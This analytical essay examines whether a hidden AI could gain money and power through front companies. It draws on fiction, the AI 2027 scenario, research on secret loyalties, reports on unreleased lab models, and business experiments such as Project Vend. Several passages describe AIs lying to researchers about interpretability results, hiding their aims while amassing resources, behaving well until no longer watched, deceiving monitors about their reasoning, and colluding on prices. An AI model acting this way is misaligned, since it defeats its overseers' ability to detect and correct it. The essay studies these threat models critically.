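Novelists and screenwriters put hidden machines behind companies well before these forecasts. In Daniel Suarez's novel *Daemon* (2006), a dying game designer leaves behind a program that monitors the news for reports of his death. When it finds one, it begins to recruit people, give them tasks and gain power over companies through their computer systems. The program carries out plans the designer made while he was alive and has no general intelligence of its own. It needs only people who will follow instructions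 out of greed, fear or belief.

In the television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016), a surveillance AI called the Machine runs a front company. The programmer who built the Machine for the US government designed it to delete its memories every night. To keep them, it invents a businessman called Ernest Thornhill, whose firm employs office workers to type the Machine's printed memories back into a computer each day. The workers don't know what they are typing. People who look for Thornhill find the company but no man, and his name isn't a cover for another person. The Machine uses the firm for labour more than profit, a use of front companies that the forecasts mostly overlook.

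### Power gained in the open

In 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario that gives dates for events over the next few years. Its leading developer, a fictional company called OpenBrain, is publicly known. OpenBrain is building the largest data centres ever, and its rivals are three to nine months behind. The US government gradually turns the AI companies into something like defence contractors, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, while China steals the leading American model and stays nearly level. By about 2029, AI has automated most of the economy without anyone needing a front company.

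In this scenario, the deception takes place inside OpenBrain. Its AI lies to researchers about the results of interpretability research (attempts to work out what goes on inside a model), apparently because the finished research could expose the AI's real aims. The news leaks and causes a huge outcry. In one of the scenario's two endings, OpenBrain carries on anyway, because China is only months behind and the decision-makers would lose power if they slowed down.

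This usefully corrects the Omega story, in which the team fears exposure most. Exposure stops a project only if someone who can stop it wants to, and a government might prefer to take it over.

People can also hide their control inside a product they sell openly. This is one of the dangers in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation. In Lamerton's summary, advanced AI makes coups easier in three ways: AI workforces may be loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI systems may have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people may have exclusive access to abilities that help them seize power. An AI with a secret loyalty does its ordinary work for its buyer but, when it matters, favours whoever secretly controls it.

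Suppose a company sells such an AI under its own name to ministries, banks and newspapers, which install it. The public can know that the AI exists, that the firm depends on it and who owns the firm. Only the AI's true loyalty is secret, and company registers don't record that. Sable-mini works the same way, except that its hidden master is the AI itself.

This method has a weakness that a shell company doesn't, because every customer can test the product. Lamerton's experiments with small language models suggest that such testing may not be enough. The models' narrow secret loyalties were hard to detect from their behaviour but did show up in the training data, which customers usually can't see.

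Even a hostile AI might need to hide only its intentions. In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, Yampolskiy imagines one that builds trust and becomes part of power grids, finance, healthcare and telecommunications until people can't manage without it. Everyone knows about the AI, and most people are glad to have it. He argues that an AI loses little by waiting because it may be functionally immortal. But waiting thirty years would also give others time to build an equally capable AI, and Sable is already sabotaging rivals within half a year.

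### What a story can and can't show

Writing a scenario out in full is a good way to check whether its steps fit together. When an author has to add something to keep the plot moving, the addition often marks an assumption that needs checking. Tegmark's scenario depends on a disinformation campaign that makes the public forget a correct suspicion. Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario depends on an AI that can outwit the world's security services but can't yet improve itself, and Gwern's depends on a researcher who sleeps through the escape. None of these is impossible, but a reader would not easily think of them from a one-line summary.

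Adding detail to a story makes it less likely to come true. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares call every detail "an opportunity for that story to be wrong". Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. If a plot has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole plot has a chance of about 11 percent. Readers tend to judge the detailed story more likely, because a vivid chain of events is easier to believe than a bare claim. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Yudkowsky and Soares describe their own story as "more plausible, and thus less realistic", because they expect the real future to be full of strange details that would be hard to believe in a novel.

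In the book's coda, however, they present only the story's ending as a prediction, not its plot. They compare it to a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, where you can predict that you will lose without knowing which moves it will make. An outcome can be likely even if every particular story that leads to it is unlikely. For example, a hundred stories with a 0.1 percent chance each, no two of which could both happen, add up to 10 percent. But the prediction depends on nearly all routes leading to the same ending, which the story of Sable doesn't establish. They accept this and say that their case depends on the arguments in the first part of the book.

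If every route requires an AI to gather resources for months before anyone identifies it, their combined probability can't exceed the chance of an AI managing that, however many routes people describe. Some routes may avoid this step. In one of the alternative openings on the If Anyone Builds It page, AI spreads through the economy with people's consent and without a sudden breakthrough, and on an ordinary day it becomes strong enough to push them aside. That might be a reason to worry about AI, but it doesn't support the front-company scenario in particular.

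Bostrom makes a bolder claim for stories. He argues that any plan a person can think of gives at best a lower bound on how quickly and efficiently a superintelligence could succeed, because the superintelligence would probably find a better plan. This holds only if the human plan would have worked. He also stipulates that the AI won't adopt a plan so stupid that present-day people can see how it would fail. A hole in one plot then doesn't damage the conclusion, since the AI would have picked another plot. That may be a fair reply for a mind vastly beyond ours, but it doesn't help the front-company scenario much, because companies matter mostly while the AI is still limited or under restraint, and a limited planner can blunder, as Clippy does.

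Kokotajlo and his co-authors tried to avoid plotting backwards from a disaster. According to AI 2027, they started from the present and repeatedly asked themselves "what would happen next", with no particular ending in mind. The same multiplication of probabilities applies to their steps. Readers can check their dates, though, and the group revises them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) moved their forecasts slightly earlier. It covers when powerful AI will arrive but doesn't settle whether anyone could use it in secret.

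The table compares the main scenarios with the Omega story. Front companies matter most in scenarios where they have years to grow, and they play little part in scenarios set inside a leading AI developer.

| Scenario | Who hides | Source of money | Intermediaries | What they hide | What ends the secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omega Team | A human team | Online piecework, then films and technology | Shell companies, lawyers, stand-ins, unwitting staff | The AI and the common owner | Some ownership comes out; the Alliance ends up governing openly |
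| Bostrom's outline | A superintelligent AI | Legal or illegal business | Persuaded or paid helpers, perhaps only one | Its abilities and aims | The AI no longer needs secrecy |
| Sable | An AI, at first from its developer | Theft, fraud, scams and freelance work | Galvanic, human proxies, criminals, researchers | Its abilities, its aims and the stolen copy | Nobody exposes it; people come to depend on it |
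| Clymer's U3 | An AI, from its developer | Its developer's budget | Its developer's own systems | Its aims and its control of those systems | The takeover itself |
| Gwern's Clippy | An escaped AI | Cryptocurrency theft | Resellers, go-betweens, synthetic faces | Its existence | Investigators examine a hacked computer within a week |
| AI 2027 | An AI, inside a well-known company | The company's open business | None needed; the government is a partner | The AI's aims | A leak, which may not stop the project |
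| Secret loyalties | People who control an AI's training | Open sales | The customers who install it | Whom the AI serves | An audit, or the moment the AI acts for its master |

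## Why would a project hide its AI instead of selling access to it?

The Omegas sell films, batteries and solar panels, but they never rent out Prometheus itself. OpenAI and Anthropic let customers send text to their models and charge by the amount of text processed. Selling access this way is far simpler than running film studios through fake suppliers in Yakutsk, and it doesn't require lying, so a project with the world's best AI would need a good reason to do anything else.

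### The case for selling

Paul Christiano, in the dissenting section he wrote for Katja Grace's summary, argued that a small group with a new technology usually sells or leases it, because the technology is more useful at a scale the group can't reach alone. Fifty people with a superb medical AI, for example, have no hospitals, patients or licences, but existing hospitals would pay for the AI. Christiano makes a partial exception for war, where a buyer may be an enemy, but he still expects allies to share technology until at most a handful of factions are left.

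Grace gives the example of a lone inventor of writing. Keeping it secret would have left the inventor with nobody to write to, even though writing speeds up later inventions so much that it might have looked like a good way to take power alone. Grace doubts that AI projects will find it hard to choose between selling and hoarding. She expects one to be obviously better in the circumstances, but thinks we don't know which.

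Selling access also pays for the next model. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of about eightfold when he wrote in 2026. Companies can use that revenue to buy more computing power, which helps them build better models and sell more. A project that doesn't sell access has to find that money elsewhere.

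The comparison with writing may understate what a small group could do by itself, though. An inventor of writing could still do only one person's work, but a group with a capable AI can run as many copies as it has chips for, so it could do the work of a large company without hiring a large staff. It would still lack customers, licences and a reputation, which it could get by founding or buying ordinary firms.

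### The case for keeping it

Some uses of AI are worth less when other people have the same AI. Suppose a trading fund has an AI that interprets company announcements better than anyone else's, and makes $100 million a year from it. If a second fund gets the same AI, both try to buy the same shares, prices adjust sooner, and the two together might make only $60 million, split evenly. Even if the first fund charged the second its entire $30 million share, it would make $40 million a year less than if it had kept the AI to itself. (These figures are invented and aren't estimates of what an AI could earn by trading.) Drug discovery is similar, because two companies with the same AI may well find the same molecule, and only one of them can patent it.

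If one factory translates its manuals with an AI, another factory's translations are worth no less. The argument for hiding an AI instead of selling access to it is therefore strongest where users would compete for the same gains, and it hardly applies to most office work.

Selling access also helps rivals, who can collect a model's answers and train their own models on them. Because of this practice, called distillation, a lead may last only months after release. Todd expects fierce competition from freely available models to keep the price of AI below its value to customers.

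Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* offers a rule of thumb based on the size of a developer's lead. If one or two developers are far ahead, they should sell access at a high markup. If several are about level, they should sell products built with their models. A developer with a narrow lead, as the newsletter believes OpenAI and Anthropic have, may do best to keep its newest model to itself and build products that competitors can't match with older ones. This would probably wreck the developer's income from selling access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has disavowed the idea, saying, "I want to put that in everyone's hands."

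Even a developer that intends to sell access to a model gets a head start by using it before release. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's programming tool Codex. He said GPT-6 Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its release and had let his team bring some plans forward by about six months. Sottiaux was talking about his own employer's product, so his claim calls for some caution. Still, Liberty rightly asks whether a developer's private lead grows faster than competitors can catch up. If each unreleased model helps to build the next one before competitors catch up with the last, releasing a model doesn't close the gap.

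### How the answer flips

Whether a project earns more by hiding its AI or by selling access depends heavily on how long rivals take to catch up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project can earn $100 million a month by selling access until rivals copy its AI, and nothing after that. If it keeps the AI to itself, it needs four months to set up its own businesses, which then earn $60 million a month until rivals develop an equally good AI on their own.

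| Time for rivals to catch up if the AI stays private | Time for rivals to copy it if the project sells access | Total from selling access | Total from own businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 6 months | $600 million | $240 million |
| 18 months | 6 months | $600 million | $840 million |
| 18 months | 15 months | $1,500 million | $840 million |

When rivals need six months to copy the AI, selling access and hiding the AI are equally good choices at a private lead of fourteen months. The project should sell while it can if its lead is shorter, and keep the AI to itself if its lead is longer, because selling would then lose most of that lead. If rivals are slow to copy, as in the last row, selling is again the better choice.

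This seems to contradict Big Technology, which recommends selling when the lead is long, but the newsletter assumes that the lead survives release. Its argument for not selling when the lead is narrow depends on price. Suppose close competitors push the income from access down to $30 million a month. A project with the eight-month lead in the first row would then earn only $180 million by selling access, compared with $240 million from its own businesses.

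The example leaves out research, which may matter more than any of these sums. A chip can't serve a customer and run an experiment at the same time. According to Liberty, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day in August 2026, at the prices customers pay. If customers would have bought that computing time, the company gave up the revenue to speed up its own work. A developer can also sell an older model to pay for a better one that it keeps.

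### Reasons for secrecy

A company can refuse to sell a model and still announce it, so the reasons above don't explain why a project would hide its AI. A project would hide it only if it feared what would happen if others found out.

One reason for a project to hide its AI is fear of seizure. Bostrom expected governments to want control of a promising project. In the discussion under Grace's summary, Christiano considered it significantly more likely that an economically dominant AI firm would have its assets confiscated than that a productive firm would start stealing the world's resources and get away with it. A firm that expects confiscation has a motive to look smaller than it is, which it can do by dividing its property among companies with no visible connection.

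Secrecy also helps prevent theft, since a thief has to know there is something to steal. But a project that hides from its own government can't ask that government for protection against foreign spies.

Regulation can also push a project to hide its AI if the rules apply only to models that the public can use. In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) asks for a law that would make companies publish the weights of any model they offer to the public, but would exempt internal models. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Gold wants to slow the companies down, but a company that had to give away whatever it released would have a strong reason to release less.

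The best-documented motive is competition between developers. When Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report on its research, it described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." It let METR publish the main conclusion, so it was hiding its methods and data more than its rapid progress. A smaller project might want to hide its progress too, because rivals who learn that something is possible have a better idea of which research to pursue.

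A known company also has reasons to publicize its work, because it needs investors and wants to recruit researchers who could work elsewhere. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the same conjecture that Sable deliberately left unproved. Anthropic evidently welcomed the attention. A project that turns down such publicity gives up a lot, so it probably already has money or greatly fears someone.

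### From internal use to hidden ownership

Internal use, open ownership of businesses and hidden ownership are separate steps. A developer takes the first step when it uses its best model only for its own research. It takes the second when it also sells products made with the model, or buys a drug company and gives it the model. It takes the third only when it hides its ownership of the drug company.

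Money is the most likely reason for a developer to go from using its AI internally to owning businesses. Research needs many chips, and a developer that doesn't sell access to its best model needs another way to pay for them unless investors will fund it indefinitely. It would probably start with products close to what it already sells. Big Technology cites Claude Code and Claude Design as signs that Anthropic is interested in more than selling access. Trading and drug discovery would be natural later choices, since those are where a developer gains most from being the only one with the model.

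Profit alone is seldom a reason to hide an AI project. A hidden subsidiary can't use its parent's name or credit, and every nominee might reveal the secret. Anthropic has also sold shares to the public, and a listed company that concealed large subsidiaries from its shareholders would risk prosecution. An owner would accept these drawbacks only if it expected openness to be worse. Software firms might refuse to buy from a company that is about to replace them. Competition authorities might block an acquisition if they knew how many other companies the owner had already bought. Readers might not trust a newspaper that belongs to an AI developer, and an owner who expects confiscation won't want to publish a list of its assets.

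Hidden ownership therefore suits a group that has political aims or fears its government better than one that only wants to get rich. The Omegas fit this description because they want newspapers as well as money.

An AI acting for itself can't legally own anything, so to get income that its developer doesn't control, it has to hide from the beginning.

### Unreleased models in late 2026

The leading developers already openly use unreleased models internally. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, and reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. In internal tests, the models were hard or impossible to control, and some gave false accounts of their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff are debating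 whether to reserve future models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all.

So the companies may keep their best models to themselves for safety reasons, even if the economics favour selling access. Mills describes some people who want the companies to sell products for business, science and mathematics but keep the underlying model private. Big Technology recommends much the same approach as a way to make money. A company that withheld its model out of sincere concern for safety could also gain a commercial advantage, and outsiders would find it hard to tell how much each motive counted.

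Internal use isn't necessarily safe either. In *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026), the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warn that companies have often not applied safeguards to the models they run internally. Mills links unreleased models to some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may hold back even when this costs it money. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

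In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton estimates from METR's chart of Anthropic's models that, between late February and late September 2026, the best model most Anthropic employees could use was ahead of the best public one by an average of about 5 points on the chart's capability index. If that index has roughly the same scale as Epoch's, this lead is about as large as the jump from the previous best model to Claude Fable 5.2.

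Anthropic is also becoming a bigger user of its own AI. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes figures from a leaked letter by the investment firm Situational Awareness. The firm estimates that Anthropic itself now accounts for roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year. It also estimates that more than 70 percent of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude. The firm bets on AI shares, so it is not a neutral source.

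In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the essay AdamYedidia is discussing, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the gap to widen. He points out that a release takes a lot of tedious work. The company has to build safeguards, deal with lawyers and cloud partners, and teach the model to make slides, which doesn't help with AI research. Each release may also anger the public once models can replace whole categories of office workers. Meanwhile, the income from today's models looks small compared with what a company could earn by reaching superintelligence first.

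Anthropic does publish some information about systems it keeps to itself. In August 2026, it described an unreleased system called Model 2 in a risk report (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world can't see inside AI companies. It proposes to track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Although a hidden project would publish none of this information, the last measure would be especially useful for detecting a company that was turning away from its customers, because it would devote less and less computing power to them.

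### Cotra's and Patel's proposals

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, would require AI companies to sell access to any model they use themselves. Like Bostrom, she worries in Planned Obsolescence that a lead of a few months could become decisive in a fast takeoff. A company with sole access to the best AI might then develop weapons that threaten the US military. Cotra considers the alternative of keeping several companies equally advanced, but thinks this would be hard to arrange and would leave them less time to work on safety. She would also require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Outside inspectors would check that companies meet both requirements.

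Under Patel's rule, no company could use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use that model for at least 90 days. He offers the rule as an amendment to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), who calls for legal speed limits on AI that improves AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, explains that Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to build AI, and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own. Brinton had proposed a stricter version of Patel's idea a week earlier, under which companies could use only publicly released models for their research.

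Both proposals raise the problem of misuse. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, requiring companies to sell access to it gives every determined user a chance to get around its safeguards. Patel replies that companies could still take time to build safeguards before release and make the public version refuse to do advanced AI research. If the safeguards are too weak for the public, he argues, they are certainly too weak for a model that is designing its successor. He compares a company that keeps such a model for research to someone who thinks a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with the baby.

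That is a good reply to a company that doesn't trust its own model, but a model that reliably does what its user asks might be fairly safe with a few hundred vetted researchers and very dangerous with a terrorist. The danger then comes from the users, and a public release adds a great many of them. Cotra's rule has the same problem. It also doesn't limit the price, so a company could comply by offering its model at a price nobody would pay.

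AdamYedidia, who otherwise found Patel's essay very convincing, doubts that 90 days without incident in a public trial would show that a model is safe for AI research. One possible reason is that a model like U3 in Clymer's story, which behaves well until it no longer has to, would easily pass such a trial.

Limits on American companies may also do little about foreign ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. Dario Amodei opposes a halt partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

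annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a way to avoid the misuse problem. The developer would file a short digital fingerprint of each new version with an auditor, then use that version only for safety tests for a fixed period, starting at perhaps ten days and possibly rising to ninety. The public would get no access. An auditor would at least know that the model existed, which is one of the facts a secret project has to conceal. But the developer has to come forward and file the fingerprint, and the Omegas would simply not have done so.

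## How much money could a hidden AI earn, and from what?

The stories suggest that a hidden AI could earn money from online piecework, freelance jobs, ordinary businesses, trading and theft. A very capable AI could probably do most of this work. But each source of income has limits that have little to do with intelligence, such as how much work customers offer, how many accounts one seller can open and how soon somebody notices.

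### Online piecework

Tegmark's Omega Team makes a profit of about $1 million a day on Mechanical Turk. At the return he describes, its invented workers would have to earn about $2 million a day. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) covers 2,676 real workers who did 3.8 million tasks. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4 percent earned more than $7.25. The average customer paid over $11 an hour, but lower-paying customers posted much more of the work.

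At $2 an hour, $2 million pays for a million hours of human work. *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems* (2016) reports that the site had over 500,000 workers in January 2011. Each day, the Omegas would have to do as much work as all of those people working two hours each. Many people who sign up for such a site rarely use it, so the work actually done was presumably much less. A profit of $1 million a day therefore looks far too high, although these figures don't give total spending on the site.

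The team would also need many accounts. Mechanical Turk allowed each worker only one, required a bank account number and enforced the limit by technical and legal means, according to *Employer Expectations, Peer Effects and Productivity* (2010). At $2 an hour for eight hours a day, an account would earn $16 a day, so the Omegas would need 125,000 of them. Software works faster than people, so fewer accounts could do the same work, but an account that finished fifty times as many jobs as anyone else would be easy to spot. A thousand accounts working at a human pace every day would earn about $5.8 million a year.

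The story also assumes that nobody else has an AI that can do these jobs. Ordinary models can now transcribe audio and label images, so a customer who doesn't need a human can pay an AI developer directly. A secret AI would have little advantage at such simple work.

### Freelance work

Freelance jobs pay better, and *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how many of them AI can do. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, including product designs, architectural plans, animations and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, a large online marketplace. The median project cost $200 and took 11.5 hours, but a few big ones raised the average to about $630 and 29 hours.

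An AI agent receives the client's instructions and files, and three people compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if most of them think its work is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects, worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Many of the failures were basic, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes.

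Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent. Its nearest competitors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, were each at about 21 percent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

This rise may have turned a loss into a profit. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on computing for each project. Spending the full $150 on all 240 projects would cost $36,000, a quarter of what the projects are worth, so an agent would need to succeed on about 25 percent of them to break even. At that cost, Fable 5 would have lost money, while Fable 5.2 would make a profit of about $23,000. Most projects cost less than the limit, so the real break-even point is probably lower. This estimate also assumes that the agent succeeds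 equally often on cheap and expensive projects, but the best agent in 2025 completed 2.5 percent of the projects and earned only 1.2 percent of the money.

An agent could earn more if it knew which of its work was good enough to send. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human judges. The AI judge approved 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's work, while people had approved 6.3 percent, so at least three in five of its approvals were wrong. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom because its actual 3D model was a mess. A client would discover this on opening the 3D file, and might say so in a public review.

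The projects include animation, the Omegas' main product. For a 60-second cartoon advertising a tree-care company, Fable 5 produced smoother movement than earlier models, but the Center for AI Safety says the result wouldn't pass as finished work. Fable 5.2 may well do better, but it would still be some way from making a series that millions of people pay for.

The index also leaves out much of what a freelancer does. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that its tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score doesn't mean that AI can do the whole job. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve working in a team or dealing with the client. Freelancers also have to find clients, agree a price and revise work that clients don't like.

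Suppose a secret AI could do all of this. The 358 freelancers whom Mazeika and colleagues recruited had earned an average of $23,364 each on Upwork, from 89 jobs and 2,341 hours of work. To make $1 million a day, the AI would have to earn as much every day as 43 of these freelancers had earned in their whole time on Upwork. But one person working 45 hours a week could do 2,341 hours in a year, so an account that earned $23,364 a year wouldn't look odd. A thousand such accounts would bring in about $23 million a year. The hard part would be getting a thousand accounts, each with its own identity, and keeping anyone from connecting them.

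### Running a business

A front company has to keep operating for months, which is harder than finishing one job. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put a Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock and set the prices, while people did the physical work.

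Claudius lost money. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It priced metal cubes without checking what they cost and sold them at a loss. It also gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. After an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would stop, but it was offering discounts again within days.

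Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and shops in San Francisco, New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Making Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering customers helped a lot. Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive, which helped less because it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused.

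Even then, Claudius needed a lot of human help beyond stacking shelves. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee mentioned that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Another employee convinced it that a colleague had been elected chief executive. Anthropic's staff did this for fun, but a front company would also meet people who wanted to cheat it, and accidentally breaking an obscure law could get it into serious trouble. Journalists at a newspaper ruined a similar shop that started with $1,000. According to Futurism, its purchases included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

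Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of the business. In Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent manages a vending machine for a simulated year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end. Andon Labs estimates that a person with a strong strategy could reach about $63,000.

In August 2026, three models ran competing vending machines on a simulated street and could email each other. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average final balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Competition lowers profits, so this isn't directly comparable with the human estimate. The models began to coordinate their prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. One AI that secretly ran all three machines wouldn't have this problem,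 because it could set all the prices itself. This advantage of hidden common ownership would be illegal in many circumstances.

A real shop run by an AI has done worse than vending machines. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market in San Francisco and gave its AI manager, Luna, $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. Luna hired workers, wrote a staff handbook and bought far too many candles. It also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then put them on sale. *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (The Star, 2026) reports that the shop lost $13,000 in about two weeks, and *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that it was still losing money fast in September. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after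 somebody reminded it of a policy it had written.

Another of Andon Labs' agents, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm using Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that within about a month the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Mona arranged the electricity, permits and suppliers competently, but it also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that weren't in any dish on the menu, apparently because it forgot what it had already ordered. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the AI cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

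*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Lukas Petersson, the head of Andon Labs, doubted people could do much better than AI at running a vending machine. He thought AI might need two more years to run something like Walmart and five for health care. He sells the idea of AI-run companies, so he may be optimistic, but he admitted that agents get overwhelmed when they do many things at once. While buying supplies for a conference, one agent lost track of orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't.

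A secret project's AI would be better than these models, some of which weren't the best available even at the time, and it probably wouldn't make mistakes like forgetting about the tomatoes. To run a shop like Andon Market, it would still have to pay $7,500 a month in rent and persuade people on the street to come in. Each small business also earns little. At $63,000 a year each, a project would need about 5,800 vending machines to earn $1 million a day, and people to refill them.

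### AI agents that hire people

Finding those people seems fairly easy. Luna and Mona recruited staff through ordinary job advertisements. In February 2026, the software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched RentAHuman, a site where AI agents can post physical tasks and pay people in cryptocurrency. More than 70,000 people signed up within 48 hours, but only 81 AI agents did, according to *When AI Becomes Boss*, from the newsletter Roko's Basilisk.

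Only 13 percent of the people connected the digital wallet they needed to be paid, so many were probably just curious. That still left about 9,100 people, more than a hundred for each agent. Tasks attracted dozens of applicants but remained unfinished days later. Though these are early figures from a site that its founder built in a weekend, they suggest that AI agents had enough willing workers but were short of useful things to pay them for and ways to get the work finished.

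Andon Labs formally employs Luna's staff in San Francisco and guarantees their pay, so they don't have to rely on an AI as an employer. A secret project would need a company to do the same, so a site like RentAHuman might help with an occasional errand but wouldn't replace a front company.

### Trading

The Omegas avoid the stock market, and Clippy thinks it too slow, but trading could earn by far the most of any lawful source here. *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) reports that the trading firm Jane Street made $39.6 billion in trading revenue in 2025 and had passed $40 billion for 2026 by the middle of August. At their peak of $100 million a day, the Omegas' films would bring in slightly less in a year than Jane Street did in 2025. Jane Street's revenue includes gains on long-term investments, but it is only one firm, and the whole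 industry earns considerably more.

Each extra dollar a trader puts into a good idea earns less than the last, because buying shares pushes up their price. Suppose an AI knows that a share is worth 1 percent more than its current price, and that every $1 million it spends raises the price by 0.1 percent. If it buys $2 million worth, it pays on average 0.1 percent above the starting price and makes about $18,000. If it buys $10 million worth, it pays on average 0.5 percent above the starting price and makes about $50,000. If it buys $20 million worth, it pays on average 1 percent above the starting price and makes nothing.

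A very successful fund may refuse money because each trading opportunity can profitably absorb only a limited amount. Renaissance Technologies, an American firm that trades using mathematical methods, closed its Medallion fund to outside investors and pays out profits so that the fund doesn't grow too large. An AI that was better at trading could find more opportunities than Renaissance does, but each would still have a limit.

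An AI project might instead try to profit from what it knows about AI. The clearest test of this idea so far is Situational Awareness, an investment fund that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner started in late 2024 with about $225 million. By early July 2026 it had grown to as much as $45 billion, 200 times its starting size, according to The Quiver Quant's *A $45B AI Fund Blew Up. Here's What Was Inside*. Some of that growth was money from new investors.

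In July, investors began to worry that companies were spending too much on AI infrastructure, and the fund's main holdings fell by between 27 and 54 percent. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that the fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. With $1 of your own and $3 borrowed, you can buy $4 of shares, and a 20 percent fall loses you 80 cents. The fund's banks demanded more collateral, so it had to sell shares, which pushed prices down further. Ken Griffin's firm Citadel bought most of the public shares it held at more than 10 percent below the market price. The fund ended the month down 67 percent, with $10 billion left.

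Aschenbrenner was right about AI, which kept improving throughout. But he had made a concentrated bet with borrowed money, and prices moved against him for long enough to force a sale. His loss shows that correct views about AI don't guarantee a profit. It doesn't show that they are worthless, since the fund was still up 80 percent on the year. A project that traded only with its own money could have waited for prices to recover.

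A secret project should worry more about how visible the fund was, because a large fund that borrows heavily can't easily hide what it buys, even if it can hide why. Large investment managers in the US have to publish lists of their shareholdings, and The Quiver Quant used them to show what the fund owned. Roytburg reports that rival traders worked out the fund's positions and bet against them, expecting it to have to sell. Fortune (2026) reports that in August the US markets regulator was demanding information from Wall Street banks about the fund's trading, though such an inquiry doesn't necessarily mean that anyone did anything wrong.

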